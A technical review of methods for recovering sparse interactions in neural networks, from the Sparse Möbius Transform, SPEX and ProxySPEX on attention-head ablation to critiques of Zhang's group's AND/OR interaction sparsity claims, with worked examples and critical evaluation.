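First, the researcher keeps components 3 to 6 and runs the model with each of the four combinations of components 1 and 2. The metric is 0 with neither, 2.0 with only 1, 0.5 with only 2 and 2.5 with both. Applying inclusion-exclusion to these four numbers gives four sums, called bins. Each bin adds up the coefficients of all sets that include the same members of {1,2}, so {2,3} and {2,5} fall into the same bin. Then the researcher does the same with components 3 and 4, keeping components 1, 2, 5 and 6.

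| Components varied | Bin | Sum | Coefficients in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | {1} | 2.0 | {1} |
| 1 and 2 | {2} | 0.5 | {2,3} and {2,5} |
| 3 and 4 | neither | 1.5 | {1} and {2,5} |
| 3 and 4 | {3} | 1.0 | {2,3} |

The remaining bins are zero. To tell which bins hold a single coefficient, the researcher repeats each group of four masks with one more component ablated throughout. Ablating a component deletes every coefficient whose set contains it, so a bin with a single coefficient either keeps its value or drops to zero. The bin with the sum 0.5 changes to −0.5 when component 3 is ablated, so two coefficients must have collided there. The bin with the sum 1.0 drops to zero when component 2 is ablated and keeps its value when 1, 5 or 6 is ablated, so it holds only the coefficient for {2,3}.

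The researcher then subtracts the known coefficient of 1.0 from the bin where {2,3} collided with another coefficient. That leaves −0.5, which vanishes only when component 5 is ablated, so it belongs to {2,5}. Subtracting known coefficients to uncover hidden ones is called peeling. In a larger problem, the researcher repeats it until no bin with a single coefficient remains.

The example uses 29 of the 64 possible masks, a modest reduction. The method becomes useful when n is large, because the number of bins has to grow only with the number of non-zero coefficients. Kang and colleagues tested it on artificial functions with 1,000 inputs and 100 non-zero coefficients, and recovered them perfectly from about 100,000 of the 2^1000 possible masks.

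### The Sparse Möbius Transform

Kang and colleagues call their version of this procedure the Sparse Möbius Transform, and prove two bounds on the number of masks it needs to find K non-zero coefficients. The number is proportional to K × n if the coefficients belong to sets drawn at random from all 2^n, and to K × t × log n if no set has more than t members. The second bound matches the compressed-sensing estimate. The difference comes from the step that identifies a set's members. Ablating the other components one at a time takes about n repeats, but ablating well-chosen groups of them takes only about t × log n, just as pooled blood tests can find a few infected soldiers with fewer tests.

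All the masks can run in parallel, because none depends on the result of another. The failure probability shrinks in proportion to 1/K as the problem grows, so the bounds don't guarantee success on a particular small problem. They also assume that the sets are scattered at random and that the other coefficients are zero. A version for noisy data allows small errors, but its proof assumes that the errors are independent and that all the non-zero coefficients are equally large.

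To see whether interactions in real models are sparse, Kang and colleagues computed every Möbius coefficient for a breast cancer classifier and two language-model tasks, with about 20 inputs each. A few thousand of the roughly one million coefficients were enough to reproduce the outputs almost perfectly, and the important ones mostly belonged to small sets of inputs. However, these coefficients measured interactions between inputs, such as words or sentences, rather than between internal components.

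### SPEX and the problem of noise

*SPEX*, by largely the same team, reports that the Möbius version fails in practice because the transform amplifies noise. A Möbius coefficient adds and subtracts measurements without averaging them. The coefficient for a set of eight components combines 256 measurements, so if each has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the coefficient's error has standard deviation 16σ. A Fourier coefficient averages the same 256 measurements, so its error has standard deviation σ/16. SPEX therefore looks for Fourier coefficients and converts them afterwards.

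SPEX is also designed to produce collisions. It draws eight random lists of components and uses them to define 256 masks, one for each combination of the lists. Two sets of components collide, meaning they fall into the same bin, if for every list they both share an odd number of members with it or both share an even number. There are 256 bins, and the procedure runs three times with new lists, so it can recover at most 768 coefficients.

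Next, SPEX repeats each group of masks with some chosen components switched from kept to ablated or from ablated to kept. This flips the sign of a Fourier coefficient only if its set contains an odd number of the chosen components, so each repeat gives one bit of information about the set in a bin. SPEX chooses the components using an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communication, so a standard decoder can identify the members of the set from the bits. For 100 inputs and sets of up to five, this takes about 33 bits, close to the minimum of 26 or 27 needed to pick one set out of 79 million.

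Three rounds of 256 masks with about 33 repeats come to roughly 25,000 model runs, and Butler and colleagues give about 20,000 for this case. The number of runs grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, n, so SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs.

In one demonstration, SPEX explained why GPT-4o mini failed a trivial variant of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of the word "trolley", but *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing that word with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found a strong interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. The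 synonym test is better evidence than a high surrogate fit because it tests a prediction on new prompts.

### ProxySPEX

To reduce the 20,000 runs further, Butler and colleagues looked for more structure in the interactions. They found that strong interactions in language models tend to be hierarchical, meaning that if a set of inputs has a large Fourier coefficient, its subsets usually do too. To measure this, they took the sets with the k largest coefficients, removed one input at a time from each, and counted how often the smaller set was also among the k largest. The rate was consistently above 80% on samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task.

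Their method, ProxySPEX, has four steps:

1. Draw random masks that keep each part with probability one half, and run the model on each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from the mask. These are many small decision trees in sequence, each trained on the errors that the earlier ones left.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees exactly, without running the model again.
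4. Keep the largest coefficients, and refit their values to the data if this improves predictions on held-out masks. About 200 coefficients were enough in their tests.

The third step can be worked by hand for A and B. A tree that splits first on A and then on B has four leaves: 0.5 and 2.8 with A ablated, and 2.7 and 3.0 with A kept. At each split on B, the average of the two leaves is the part that does not depend on B, and half their difference is the part that does. These are 1.65 and −1.15 on the ablated side, and 2.85 and −0.15 on the kept side. Combining the two sides in the same way at the split on A gives 2.25 for the constant, −0.6 for A, −0.65 for B and −0.5 for the two together. These are the exact Fourier coefficients of v.

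Trees suit hierarchical functions because they grow one split at a time. If A has an effect alone, the first split finds it, and the next split can then find how B changes that effect. On four datasets, the surrogate's fit was 15% to 25% better than that of a LASSO using only single inputs, and it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. The time saving was smaller, about threefold for a small text model and fivefold for a larger image-and-text model, because fitting the trees also takes time.

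Butler and colleagues use a multiple of n × log₂ n masks, a rule they call a heuristic. This rule follows from the compressed-sensing estimate if the number of important coefficients grows in proportion to n. No theorem guarantees that the trees will find the right interactions from that many masks.

### The attention-head experiment

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX by ablating heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which took 1.7 seconds per mask. The 120 history questions were the first part of a set of 231 from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and the researchers used the other 111 for testing. Each group of 96 heads came from three consecutive layers (1–3, 14–16 or 30–32), and all layers outside the group stayed intact.

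Each group had 5,000 random masks, or about 8 × n × log₂ n. Butler and colleagues compensated for the zeroed heads in each layer by scaling up the output of the remaining ones, doubling it if half the heads remained. They fitted ProxySPEX and the LASSO to the same 5,000 results and used each fitted formula to choose which heads to keep at several pruning levels. A third method, best-of-5,000, tried 5,000 random sets of the required size and kept the one with the highest accuracy.

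ProxySPEX gave the highest test accuracy at every pruning level and in every group of layers. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* reports that pruning could raise accuracy above that of the full model. Butler and colleagues split the variance of their fitted formula into single-head effects and interactions. Single heads accounted for most of the variance in the early layers. Interactions mattered more in the later layers, especially those between heads in the same layer.

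Some of that within-layer interaction could come from the rescaling. Ablating a head also strengthens the others in its layer, by 3% if all 32 were present and by 7% if only 16 were. The effect of ablating one head therefore depends on how many others are already missing, whatever the heads compute. The rescaling applied equally to the early layers, where interactions were weak, so it can't easily explain the whole increase with depth. The accuracy comparison used 111 questions, so at 70% accuracy the standard error for one pruned model is about 4 percentage points. Comparisons between methods are more precise because all the methods were tested on the same questions.

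### What 5,000 random masks give that 4,560 pairs do not

Measuring all 4,560 pairs in a group directly would have taken slightly fewer masks (4,657, including those for the single heads and the intact model). It would have given the exact pairwise interactions in the intact model for those 120 questions. Random masks instead estimate each pair's average interaction over random states of the other 94 heads. The formula for sampled masks gives a standard error for each pair of about 0.06 times the standard deviation of accuracy across masks. An average interaction would have to be about 0.16 of those standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detection at the usual significance level, although fitting the other effects at the same time reduces the noise.

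Pairwise measurements would be a poor guide to pruning. To predict the effect of removing 48 heads, a researcher would add up 48 single effects and 1,128 pairwise interactions, all measured with nearly every head intact. The sum would leave out 17,296 triples and every larger set, and any consistent error in the pairwise measurements would accumulate. Random masks test the model with many heads removed, as pruning does, so a formula fitted to the results only has to interpolate. They can also reveal interactions among three or more heads, which are far too numerous to test directly by ablation.

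The better design therefore depends on the quantity being estimated. The random masks are the natural choice for studying the effect of pruning half the heads. Double ablation is more accurate and takes less compute for testing whether two particular heads compensate for each other in an otherwise intact model.

### When hierarchy fails

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on an artificial function built from ten random sets of five inputs, with no coefficients on smaller sets. Boosted trees did poorly on it. Each term flips sign whenever one of its five inputs changes, so fixing only four of them doesn't change the average output. Early splits therefore don't reduce the error, and the tree-fitting algorithm has no basis for choosing the right inputs.

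It isn't clear how often real components behave like this. Butler and colleagues measured the hierarchy rate, which was above 80%, only on functions that SPEX had already fitted with an R² above 0.9. Their samples therefore leave out any function that SPEX could not describe with a limited number of low-order coefficients.

The Fourier expansion also makes many functions look hierarchical. If a behaviour needs five heads and none of them has any effect without the other four, the Möbius expansion has a single fifth-order term. The Fourier expansion has 32 coefficients of equal size, one for every subset of the five heads, which would score 100% for hierarchy. The same is true of the three interchangeable components. A high rate is therefore evidence that boosted trees have a good chance of working, but not that the model builds large interactions out of smaller ones.

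### Good fit far from the intact model

In a model with 96 heads, as in GPT-2 small with its 144, masks that keep each head with probability one half give almost no direct evidence about the intact model or versions with only a few heads ablated. The chance that such a mask ablates five or fewer of the 96 heads is below one in 10^21.

Suppose ten heads form a circuit that adds 3 logits to the metric only if all ten are present, and the other heads contribute a variance of 1. A random mask that keeps each head with probability 1/2 keeps the whole circuit about once in 1,024 draws, so the circuit adds less than 0.01 to the variance. A formula that leaves it out would still have an R² of 0.99 but would be wrong by 3 logits on the intact model. Only about five of 5,000 masks would keep the whole circuit.

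Masking half of a whole model can also remove heads it depends on. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found two heads in Llama-3.1-8B for which removing either one alone lowers average accuracy on mathematics by 81 percentage points. If each of the 1,024 heads were ablated with probability one half, three masks in four would remove at least one of these two, and most of the data would come from a model that can barely answer. Butler and colleagues limited this problem by leaving 29 of the 32 layers intact. Keeping more heads in each mask would also help, but SPEX's decoding depends on masks that keep half the parts on average.

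### Sparsity depends on the expansion

A behaviour that needs ten heads together has one non-zero Möbius coefficient and 1,024 non-zero Fourier coefficients, each of them tiny. The counts are reversed for the parity pattern of ten heads. If every interaction has order five or less, the difference is limited, because one term in either expansion becomes at most 32 terms in the other. The choice of expansion therefore matters much less when a researcher assumes low order than when they assume sparsity.

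Converting Fourier coefficients to Möbius coefficients also magnifies errors. The conversion multiplies the sum of the relevant Fourier coefficients by 2 for each member of the set, so an error of 0.01 in one of them becomes an error of 0.08 in the Möbius coefficient of a triple. Using the Fourier expansion reduces noise during recovery, but the noise returns if the researcher converts the result to Möbius coefficients.

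More recent evidence for sparsity has the same limits. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) applied SPEX to two functions derived from a protein model, with a budget of 100,000 runs and interactions up to order five. Surrogates with relatively few Fourier coefficients predicted these functions well on average, and most of the variance was in the lower orders. However, a search that stops at order five cannot find a larger interaction.

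### Correcting the proxy

ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the fitted trees, which may differ from those of the model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* and propose a correction, ProxySHAP. It calculates the trees' interactions exactly, uses the same masks to estimate the interactions in the trees' errors, and adds the two. The sum is correct once every mask has been measured, even if the trees fit badly. ProxySHAP also replaces the extraction through Fourier coefficients, whose computation can grow as 4^depth for each tree, with a much faster calculation that doesn't require cutting off small coefficients.

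Across 54 datasets, Thies and colleagues report lower errors than ProxySPEX and the other leading estimator at both small and large budgets. But the correction can also make estimates worse, because its variance for Shapley interactions up to order k grows in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of masks. With 96 heads, n^(k−1) is 96 for pairs and 9,216 for triples, so 5,000 masks would be too few to correct third-order interactions reliably. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 components. For larger problems, a researcher usually has to use the uncorrected interactions from the trees, with no guarantee that more masks will remove their errors.

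### Ignoring interactions altogether

Bair and colleagues instead treat interactions as noise. They assume that a few heads matter for each task and that their effects roughly add, then fit a LASSO with one coefficient per head. Under this assumption, 100 to 300 masks are enough to search all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the five heads they found lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by about 1 point on general benchmarks.

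They compared this with ProxySPEX by letting each method choose five heads to ablate:

| Method | Heads searched | Masks | Change on GSM8K (points) | Change on arithmetic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | −41.9 | −61.2 |
| First-order LASSO | 1,024 | 300 | −41.1 | −61.2 |
| First-order LASSO | 1,024 | 100 | −34.1 | −46.1 |

ProxySPEX had only a tenth of the masks its designers used, but it had an advantage because the three layers it searched contain the two heads that account for most of the damage. The result shows that a researcher can find heads with large effects without modelling interactions, but not that the interactions are small. A first-order search would tend to miss heads that matter only in combination.

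Bair and colleagues' other results suggest that interactions affect even this task. They tried two exhaustive searches using direct ablations. One measured all 1,024 heads once and took the five with the largest effects. The other removed the head with the largest effect, measured the rest again, and repeated this until it had five. If effects added, both searches would choose the same heads, apart from noise. But removing the heads from the repeated search did more damage on all four capabilities tested. Scores fell by 87.5 points instead of 59.9 on a test of whether the model produces swear words, and by 59.3 instead of 43.4 on rhyming. Redundancy would explain this, because removing one head raises the importance of its backups. The evaluations used small samples, so part of the gap may be noise.

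### Checking recovered interactions

Single ablations cannot determine an interaction, however often they are repeated. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports the same limit for gradients when two components interact but have no individual effects. A researcher therefore has to include the pair in the formula and use masks that can distinguish its effect from the others.

Masks that separate the effects of single components well may still fail to separate the effects of pairs. Suppose a researcher ablates exactly one of two components in every mask. The results show which component matters more, but they contain no information about the interaction between the two, and a sparse fit may assign the interaction's effect to something else. *Mechanistic Tomography* recommends testing recovered interactions on a second set of masks with a different design.

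For the 96 heads, a researcher could ablate each head alone and each of the 50 strongest pairs in the fitted formula, leaving the rest of the model intact. This would take 147 masks and add about four minutes to the two and a half hours spent on the random ones. Logit difference would be a better metric than accuracy, which moves in steps of 1/120 and would hide most small interactions. The results would show which interactions also exist in the model people use, but a mismatch would not prove the fitted formula wrong, because the formula describes an average over damaged models.

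## Do neural networks encode only a small number of AND and OR interactions?

SPEX and ProxySPEX rely on strong interactions being rare, because finding them would otherwise take too much computation. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University claims that they are rare in trained networks. The group argues that the network's output on any one input is the sum of a few dozen terms, each a logical AND or OR between parts of the input. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) gives the latest version of the argument, with tests on language models of up to 14 billion parameters.

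In this section, the parts are input variables, such as words or image patches, not attention heads or neurons. Here v(S) is the model's output when the variables in S keep their original values and every other variable is set to a fixed baseline. This output is usually the log odds of an answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability.

### The two formulas and the matching theorem

An AND interaction takes effect only when every variable in a set is visible. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, give the example of "raining cats and dogs", which means heavy rain only if all the words are there. An OR interaction takes effect when at least one variable in the set is visible. In a film review, either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to signal a negative opinion.

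To use both kinds, the researcher splits the output under every mask into two parts, v(T) = v_and(T) + v_or(T), and applies one formula to each:

I_and(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v_and(T), summed over all subsets T of S

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v_or(N without T), summed over all subsets T of S

I_and is the Möbius coefficient, which starts from the fully masked input. I_or is the interaction I from the beginning of this report, which starts from the intact input and measures what disappears when parts of that input are removed.

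The matching theorem says that these terms reproduce the output under every mask T:

v(T) = v(nothing visible) + Σ I_and(S) + Σ I_or(S),

where the first sum covers the non-empty sets S that lie wholly inside T, and the second covers the sets that share at least one member with T.

Chen and colleagues stress that the theorem holds however the researcher splits the output between AND and OR interactions. This follows from the inclusion-exclusion principle, because the AND terms for any table of numbers add back up to the table, and swapping "visible" and "masked" turns the OR formula into the AND formula. The theorem is therefore equally true of a trained network, an untrained one and a table of random numbers. With ten variables, there are 1,024 outputs to match and 2,048 interactions to match them with, so an exact match is no evidence about the network. The claim that only a few of the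 interactions are large, by contrast, could be false.

### Choosing the split that looks sparsest

Researchers can split v(T) into AND and OR parts differently for every mask T. Chen and colleagues write v_and(T) = v(T)/2 + γ(T) and v_or(T) = v(T)/2 − γ(T), then choose the γ values that minimize the sum of the sizes of all the interactions. They justify this LASSO-like penalty by Occam's razor.

The table splits the four values for A and B (0.5, 2.7, 2.8 and 3.0) in several ways, treating A and B as two words. An AND of a single word is the same as an OR of it, so the table adds the two.

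| Split | A | B | A AND B | A OR B | Sum of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to AND | 2.2 | 2.3 | −2.0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Half to each | 1.2 | 1.3 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Everything to OR | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| A mixture | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

All four rows reproduce the data exactly. No split can have a sum below 2.5, because every interaction is active on the full input and they must add up to the total effect. The last two rows both reach that minimum, as does every split between them, but A has an effect of its own in only one of those two rows. Minimising the sum therefore can't single out one split, even with perfect data and a perfect optimiser.

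The same problem occurs in real networks. Chen and colleagues ran the optimisation on one sentence and one BERT model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, using two different starting values of γ. The 100 strongest interactions from the two runs overlapped by only 21%. If the sentence had ten variables, there would be 1,024 possible interactions, and two random sets of 100 would overlap by about 10%. The observed overlap would then be only about twice that expected by chance.

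The group's remedy is to analyse several networks at once. For each set of variables, the new objective mainly penalises the strongest value found in any of the networks, so an interaction that appears in all of them is penalised little more than one that appears in a single network. Chen and colleagues report that the resulting interactions are slightly less sparse but shared more often across networks. Preferring agreement is a sensible convention for choosing one answer from many, but the outputs of a single network still do not determine its AND and OR interactions.

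The choice of split also affects work on current language models. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) all learn the split by minimising the same sum. If two versions of a model give different interactions, some of the difference could come from where the optimiser stopped.

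### How many interactions are salient?

An interaction counts as salient if its size exceeds a threshold, and the group's papers set the threshold in different ways. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (2023), Ren, Gao and colleagues tested three language models on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, using only AND interactions. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023), Zhou, Tang and colleagues studied KataGo, an open-source Go program.

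| Network | Variables | Threshold | Average or typical number of salient interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 10 words | 5% of the strongest interaction | 29 of 1,024 |
| LLaMA-7B | 10 words | 5% of the strongest interaction | 51 of 1,024 |
| Aquila-7B | 10 words | 5% of the strongest interaction | 30 of 1,024 |
| Language models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and image classifiers | 10 phrases or patches | 2% of the average total effect | 10 to 79 of 2,048 |
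| KataGo's value network | 10 stones | 15% of the strongest interaction | 100 to 250 |

The counts for language models are small, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear trend with model size. The rows are not directly comparable, though, because the threshold is tied to the strongest interaction, so one unusually large term raises it and fewer of the others pass. KataGo has the most salient interactions despite the strictest threshold, so Go positions seem to take more interactions to describe than sentences do.

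Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of the output the salient interactions explain. Using only the 100 strongest of the 2,048 interactions, they predicted the output under all 1,024 masks with an R² of 0.997. Replacing 1,024 outputs with 100 numbers is a large compression, but the interactions were computed from those same outputs, so the test does not involve new data. It would be useful to compare this fit with one that uses only the ten single-word effects, which might already be good, as additive formulas were for Yavuz's groups of neurons.

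### What the sparsity theorem proves

Ren and colleagues set out to prove that sparsity is to be expected. Their theorem has three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than M variables.
- The average output over all masks with m visible variables does not fall as m increases.
- Masking does not make the average output collapse. If m′ of m variables stay visible, at least (m′/m)^p of the average effect remains, for some constant p.

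The proof works with totals, not individual interactions. Let A_k be the sum of all the interactions of order k. A given set of k variables is fully visible in a random mask of size m with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), so the average output at size m, measured from the fully masked input, is

A_1 × C(m,1)/C(n,1) + A_2 × C(m,2)/C(n,2) + … + A_M × C(m,M)/C(n,M).

The averages therefore determine the totals. If the averages rise smoothly, the totals can grow only as a power of n, roughly n^p.

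To get from a total to a count, the theorem uses a cancellation factor η_k, which is A_k divided by the sum of the sizes of all the order-k interactions. It is 1 if they all have the same positive sign and near 0 if positive and negative ones cancel. The number of order-k interactions larger than a threshold τ is then at most

|A_k| / (τ × |η_k|).

Substituting the definition of η_k into this bound leaves the sum of the sizes divided by τ, which limits the number of large entries in any list of numbers. The theorem therefore implies sparsity only if η_k is not too small, which the three conditions do not ensure. Adding 5 to the interaction of one pair of words and subtracting 5 from that of another leaves A_2 unchanged, so none of the averages change and the second and third conditions still hold. Repeating this for other pairs and larger sets would make the interactions dense without violating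 any condition.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is much weaker when interactions nearly cancel, but argue that it is still far below the number of possible interactions unless η_k is exponentially small. Zhang and colleagues used a single factor for all orders and found that it was above 0.1 on more than 96.6% of inputs to language models, with a mean of 0.376, and on more than 86.9% of inputs to image classifiers, with a mean of 0.247. So cancellation is substantial in practice but not extreme, at least with ten variables.

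Trained networks meet the other conditions most of the time. The average output rose steadily with the number of visible words on 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences, depending on the model, and p was usually between 0.9 and 1.5. The other sentences had more salient interactions, averaging 43 to 80 instead of 29 to 51, but that is still few out of 1,024, so a steady rise is not necessary for sparsity. The condition on order was hardly tested, because setting M to 9 with ten variables excludes just one of the 1,024 interactions. The resulting bounds were 184 to 293, four to seven times the actual counts.

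The number of interactions in longer inputs is less certain. In a later version of the theorem, the bound grows roughly with the square of the number of variables, so it would increase about fourfold from 10 to 20. With about 20 inputs, Kang and colleagues needed a few thousand Möbius coefficients to reproduce outputs almost perfectly. They used only AND terms and a stricter standard than a salience threshold, so the two results don't conflict. But finding a few dozen interactions among ten words doesn't imply that there would be a few hundred among twenty.

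Ren and colleagues also list cases in which interactions are not sparse. One is an output that depends on whether the number of visible variables is odd or even, and another is a sine function of the inputs. A third is a large OR, as when any one of many blue patches is enough to recognise the sky. A single OR interaction can represent this, but using only AND interactions requires one for every non-empty subset of the patches, just as three interchangeable components need seven Möbius terms. This is the main argument for using both AND and OR interactions.

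### Noise and the tolerance

The remaining case is random noise in the output, which high-order interactions magnify. SPEX avoids this by working with Fourier coefficients. Zhang's group instead kept the AND and OR terms and allowed a small error in each output, up to 2% of the average total effect. Within that limit, the optimiser chooses the errors that make the interactions sparsest.

A 2% tolerance on each output allows much larger changes in the interactions. A fifth-order interaction combines 32 outputs, so the optimiser can change it by up to 64% of the total effect by moving each output by 2%. For the single tenth-order interaction, the limit is about 20 times the total effect. The optimiser can't do this for every interaction at once, because they share the same outputs, but the procedure still causes some of the weakness of high-order interactions in these experiments. Ignoring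 these interactions is reasonable when rounding errors alone would be larger, but then the finding is that they are unnecessary for predicting the output to within 2%, not that they are absent.

### Ten chosen variables and a baseline

The procedure needs the model's output under all 2^n masks of n variables, so n has to be small. For language models, Zhang and colleagues selected about ten meaningful words or phrases by hand in each of 100 sentences. For images, they divided an early layer's output into 25 blocks and used the ten with the highest average activation. They left everything else unmasked.

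The number of interactions measured depends on which words or phrases are chosen as variables. If the rest of the text stays visible, the measured interaction between two chosen words includes every larger interaction that joins them to that text, by the rule that Gevaert and Saeys give for a fixed context. Dozens of interactions among words in a long prompt could therefore appear as one pairwise term. Grouping words into phrases also changes the count. If "raining cats and dogs" is one variable, its meaning is a first-order effect, whereas four separate words would need a fourth-order interaction. A person who picks sensible phrases has therefore already identified some of the interactions before measuring any.

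Researchers must also choose a baseline, the vector that replaces a masked word. The group describes this vector as a state of no information, but a language model still processes it as an input. Changing the baseline can make an interaction appear or disappear, as in the earlier example of a model that multiplies two inputs. According to Ren and colleagues, in other work the group used sparsity as the criterion for choosing baselines for Shapley values. If a researcher tunes the baseline, the split and the tolerance to make the result sparse, the final count measures how short a description can be found. A fair test would apply the same tuning to a control, such as an untrained network.

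### The Go study

The choice of masks can create interactions, as in the Go program KataGo. Its value network estimates the probability that White will win. Zhou and colleagues chose five white and five black stones on each board and removed them in every combination, leaving the other stones in place. Most of the interactions they found were high-order, involving many stones.

Zhou and colleagues traced the high-order interactions to the masks, which can leave many more stones of one color than the other. Real games always have similar numbers of black and white stones, so the network was rarely trained on unbalanced boards, and its score levels off when one side has many more stones. This leveling off shows up as high-order interactions, although it has little to do with the shapes the stones form. They subtracted a learned correction for each degree of imbalance and added an extra penalty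 on interactions among six or more stones, which made the high-order interactions much weaker.

Zhou and colleagues wanted to teach players new patterns, so they calculated the contributions of 50 groups of stones and showed them to professional players, who were also co-authors. Some contributions matched the players' understanding, such as one involving a white stone that wasted a move, but others confused them. In the network's score for one game, one trio of stones contributed an advantage of 1.00 for White, while another trio, sharing two of the same stones, contributed 1.15 for Black. The confusing contributions could be insights that humans lack or artefacts of the corrections and the masks, and the players' opinions can't show which. Playing out positions with and without the pattern would be a better test.

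### Do the same interactions appear elsewhere?

The group's best response to the objection that these interactions are arbitrary is that they recur. An interaction that appears in different networks and on different inputs is less likely to be an accident of the optimisation.

Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model based on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. The two models in each pair shared a large part of their interactions, especially single effects and pairwise interactions, but they drew no strong conclusion about orders 8 to 10. Zhang and colleagues extracted the shared interactions with Chen and colleagues' method, which favours agreement between networks, so the method itself produces some of the overlap. When Chen and colleagues minimised the sum of interaction sizes separately for a small and a large BERT model, the overlap was much lower.

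To test transfer between inputs, Zhang and colleagues used images of faces and 3D models of motorbikes, each divided into nine annotated parts. The 100 most frequent salient interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in an average face and 68.7% in an average motorbike. These figures also need a baseline. Nine parts have 9 single effects and 36 pairs, or 81 terms if each pair can be an AND or an OR, so a list of 100 can include all of them. If most salient interactions are of low order, coverage will be high almost automatically.

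A further experiment used two copies of VGG-16, an image classifier, trained on separate halves of the same dataset. More than 70% of the first-order effect in one copy also appeared in the other, compared with 32.75% at the sixth order. Zhang and colleagues conclude that simple interactions generalise better. But noise would produce a similar decline, because its variance doubles with each order, so the comparison can't fully distinguish overfitted patterns from those that are hard to measure.

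### How interactions change during training

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, followed image, text and 3D classifiers through training and found two phases. Before training, medium-order interactions dominate. In the first phase, these shrink and low-order ones grow. In the second, the network gradually learns interactions of increasingly high order, starting about when the gap between training and test loss begins to widen. This timing suggests that high-order interactions are a sign of overfitting.

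The initial pattern is roughly what random outputs would give. Ten variables can form 252 sets of five, more than of any other size, and noise is stronger at higher orders, so its total strength peaks near the middle.

Ren and colleagues explain the second phase by treating training as a regression on the final network's interactions with steadily decreasing noise. Because the variance of the noise on an order-k term is proportional to 2^k, the best solution under heavy noise keeps the low-order terms and suppresses the rest. As the noise falls, higher orders return. The predicted distributions matched the measured ones well, but the prediction starts from the finished network's interactions, and the noise level for each point in training was chosen to fit best. The theory therefore explains the sequence in which interactions return, but not the timing. *Monitoring Primitive Interactions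 During the Training of DNNs* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests the same idea in finer detail by tracking how networks learn and forget individual interactions.

### What does it mean to encode an interaction?

The group uses "encode" in a weak sense. Ren and colleagues write in the 2024 paper that a non-zero AND interaction means the whole network is equivalent to one that contains this AND relationship, even though no neuron represents it. Zhang and colleagues say the entire network encodes the interactions and contrast this with research on neurons and circuits.

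In mechanistic interpretability, "encode" normally refers to something inside the network, which outputs alone can't establish. A network could compute "A or B" by taking the larger of two signals, by adding the signals and subtracting their product, or by using a backup that starts working only when the main pathway fails. All three methods give the same output for each combination of A and B, so they have the same interactions. In the IOI task, masking words would presumably reveal an interaction between the two occurrences of "John", since the answer depends on the repetition. It would not reveal that some heads detect the repetition and others copy "Mary".

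The 2024 paper accepts that a simple model can match a network's outputs without using the same inference patterns. It cites two general criticisms of explanations fitted after training, Rudin's warning that inaccurate ones can do harm in high-stakes decisions and a similar argument by Ghassemi and others about medicine. The group replies that its interactions are sparse, match the output under every mask, recur across inputs, and consistently favour the same category. Most such explanations can't show as much, but all four properties concern the relation between inputs and outputs. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* also acknowledges that no theory guarantees that a salient interaction represents a meaningful concept. Zhang and colleagues go further and accept that other representations are possible, and that theirs is "not fully equivalent to the true function".

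Given those concessions, the defensible claim is that a network's outputs for about ten parts of an input can often be described briefly with ANDs and ORs. Such a description can still be useful, as SPEX's analysis of the trolley problem showed.

The formulas do not require the variables to be inputs, so researchers could ask the same question about components. An OR term suits backup heads well because it describes an effect that persists until the last head is removed. The data already exist in Aghilar and colleagues' enumeration of ten IOI heads and Yavuz's enumeration of twelve neurons. Counting the AND and OR terms needed to reproduce those results would show whether sparsity extends from words to heads and neurons. To be convincing, the count would have to stay low across several starting values of γ and be clearly lower than the count for the same results in shuffled order.

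## Does grouping components make the measurement affordable?

The AND-OR studies could test every mask because they described each input with about ten variables. Researchers can similarly reduce the number of variables for components by sorting them into groups and keeping or ablating each group as a whole, so that the number of masks depends on the number of groups. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 2^26 = 67,108,864 masks, while the seven classes that Wang and colleagues sorted them into have 2^7 = 128. At 1.7 seconds per mask, one GPU would take 3.6 years to test every mask of the heads and 3.6 minutes to test every mask of the classes.

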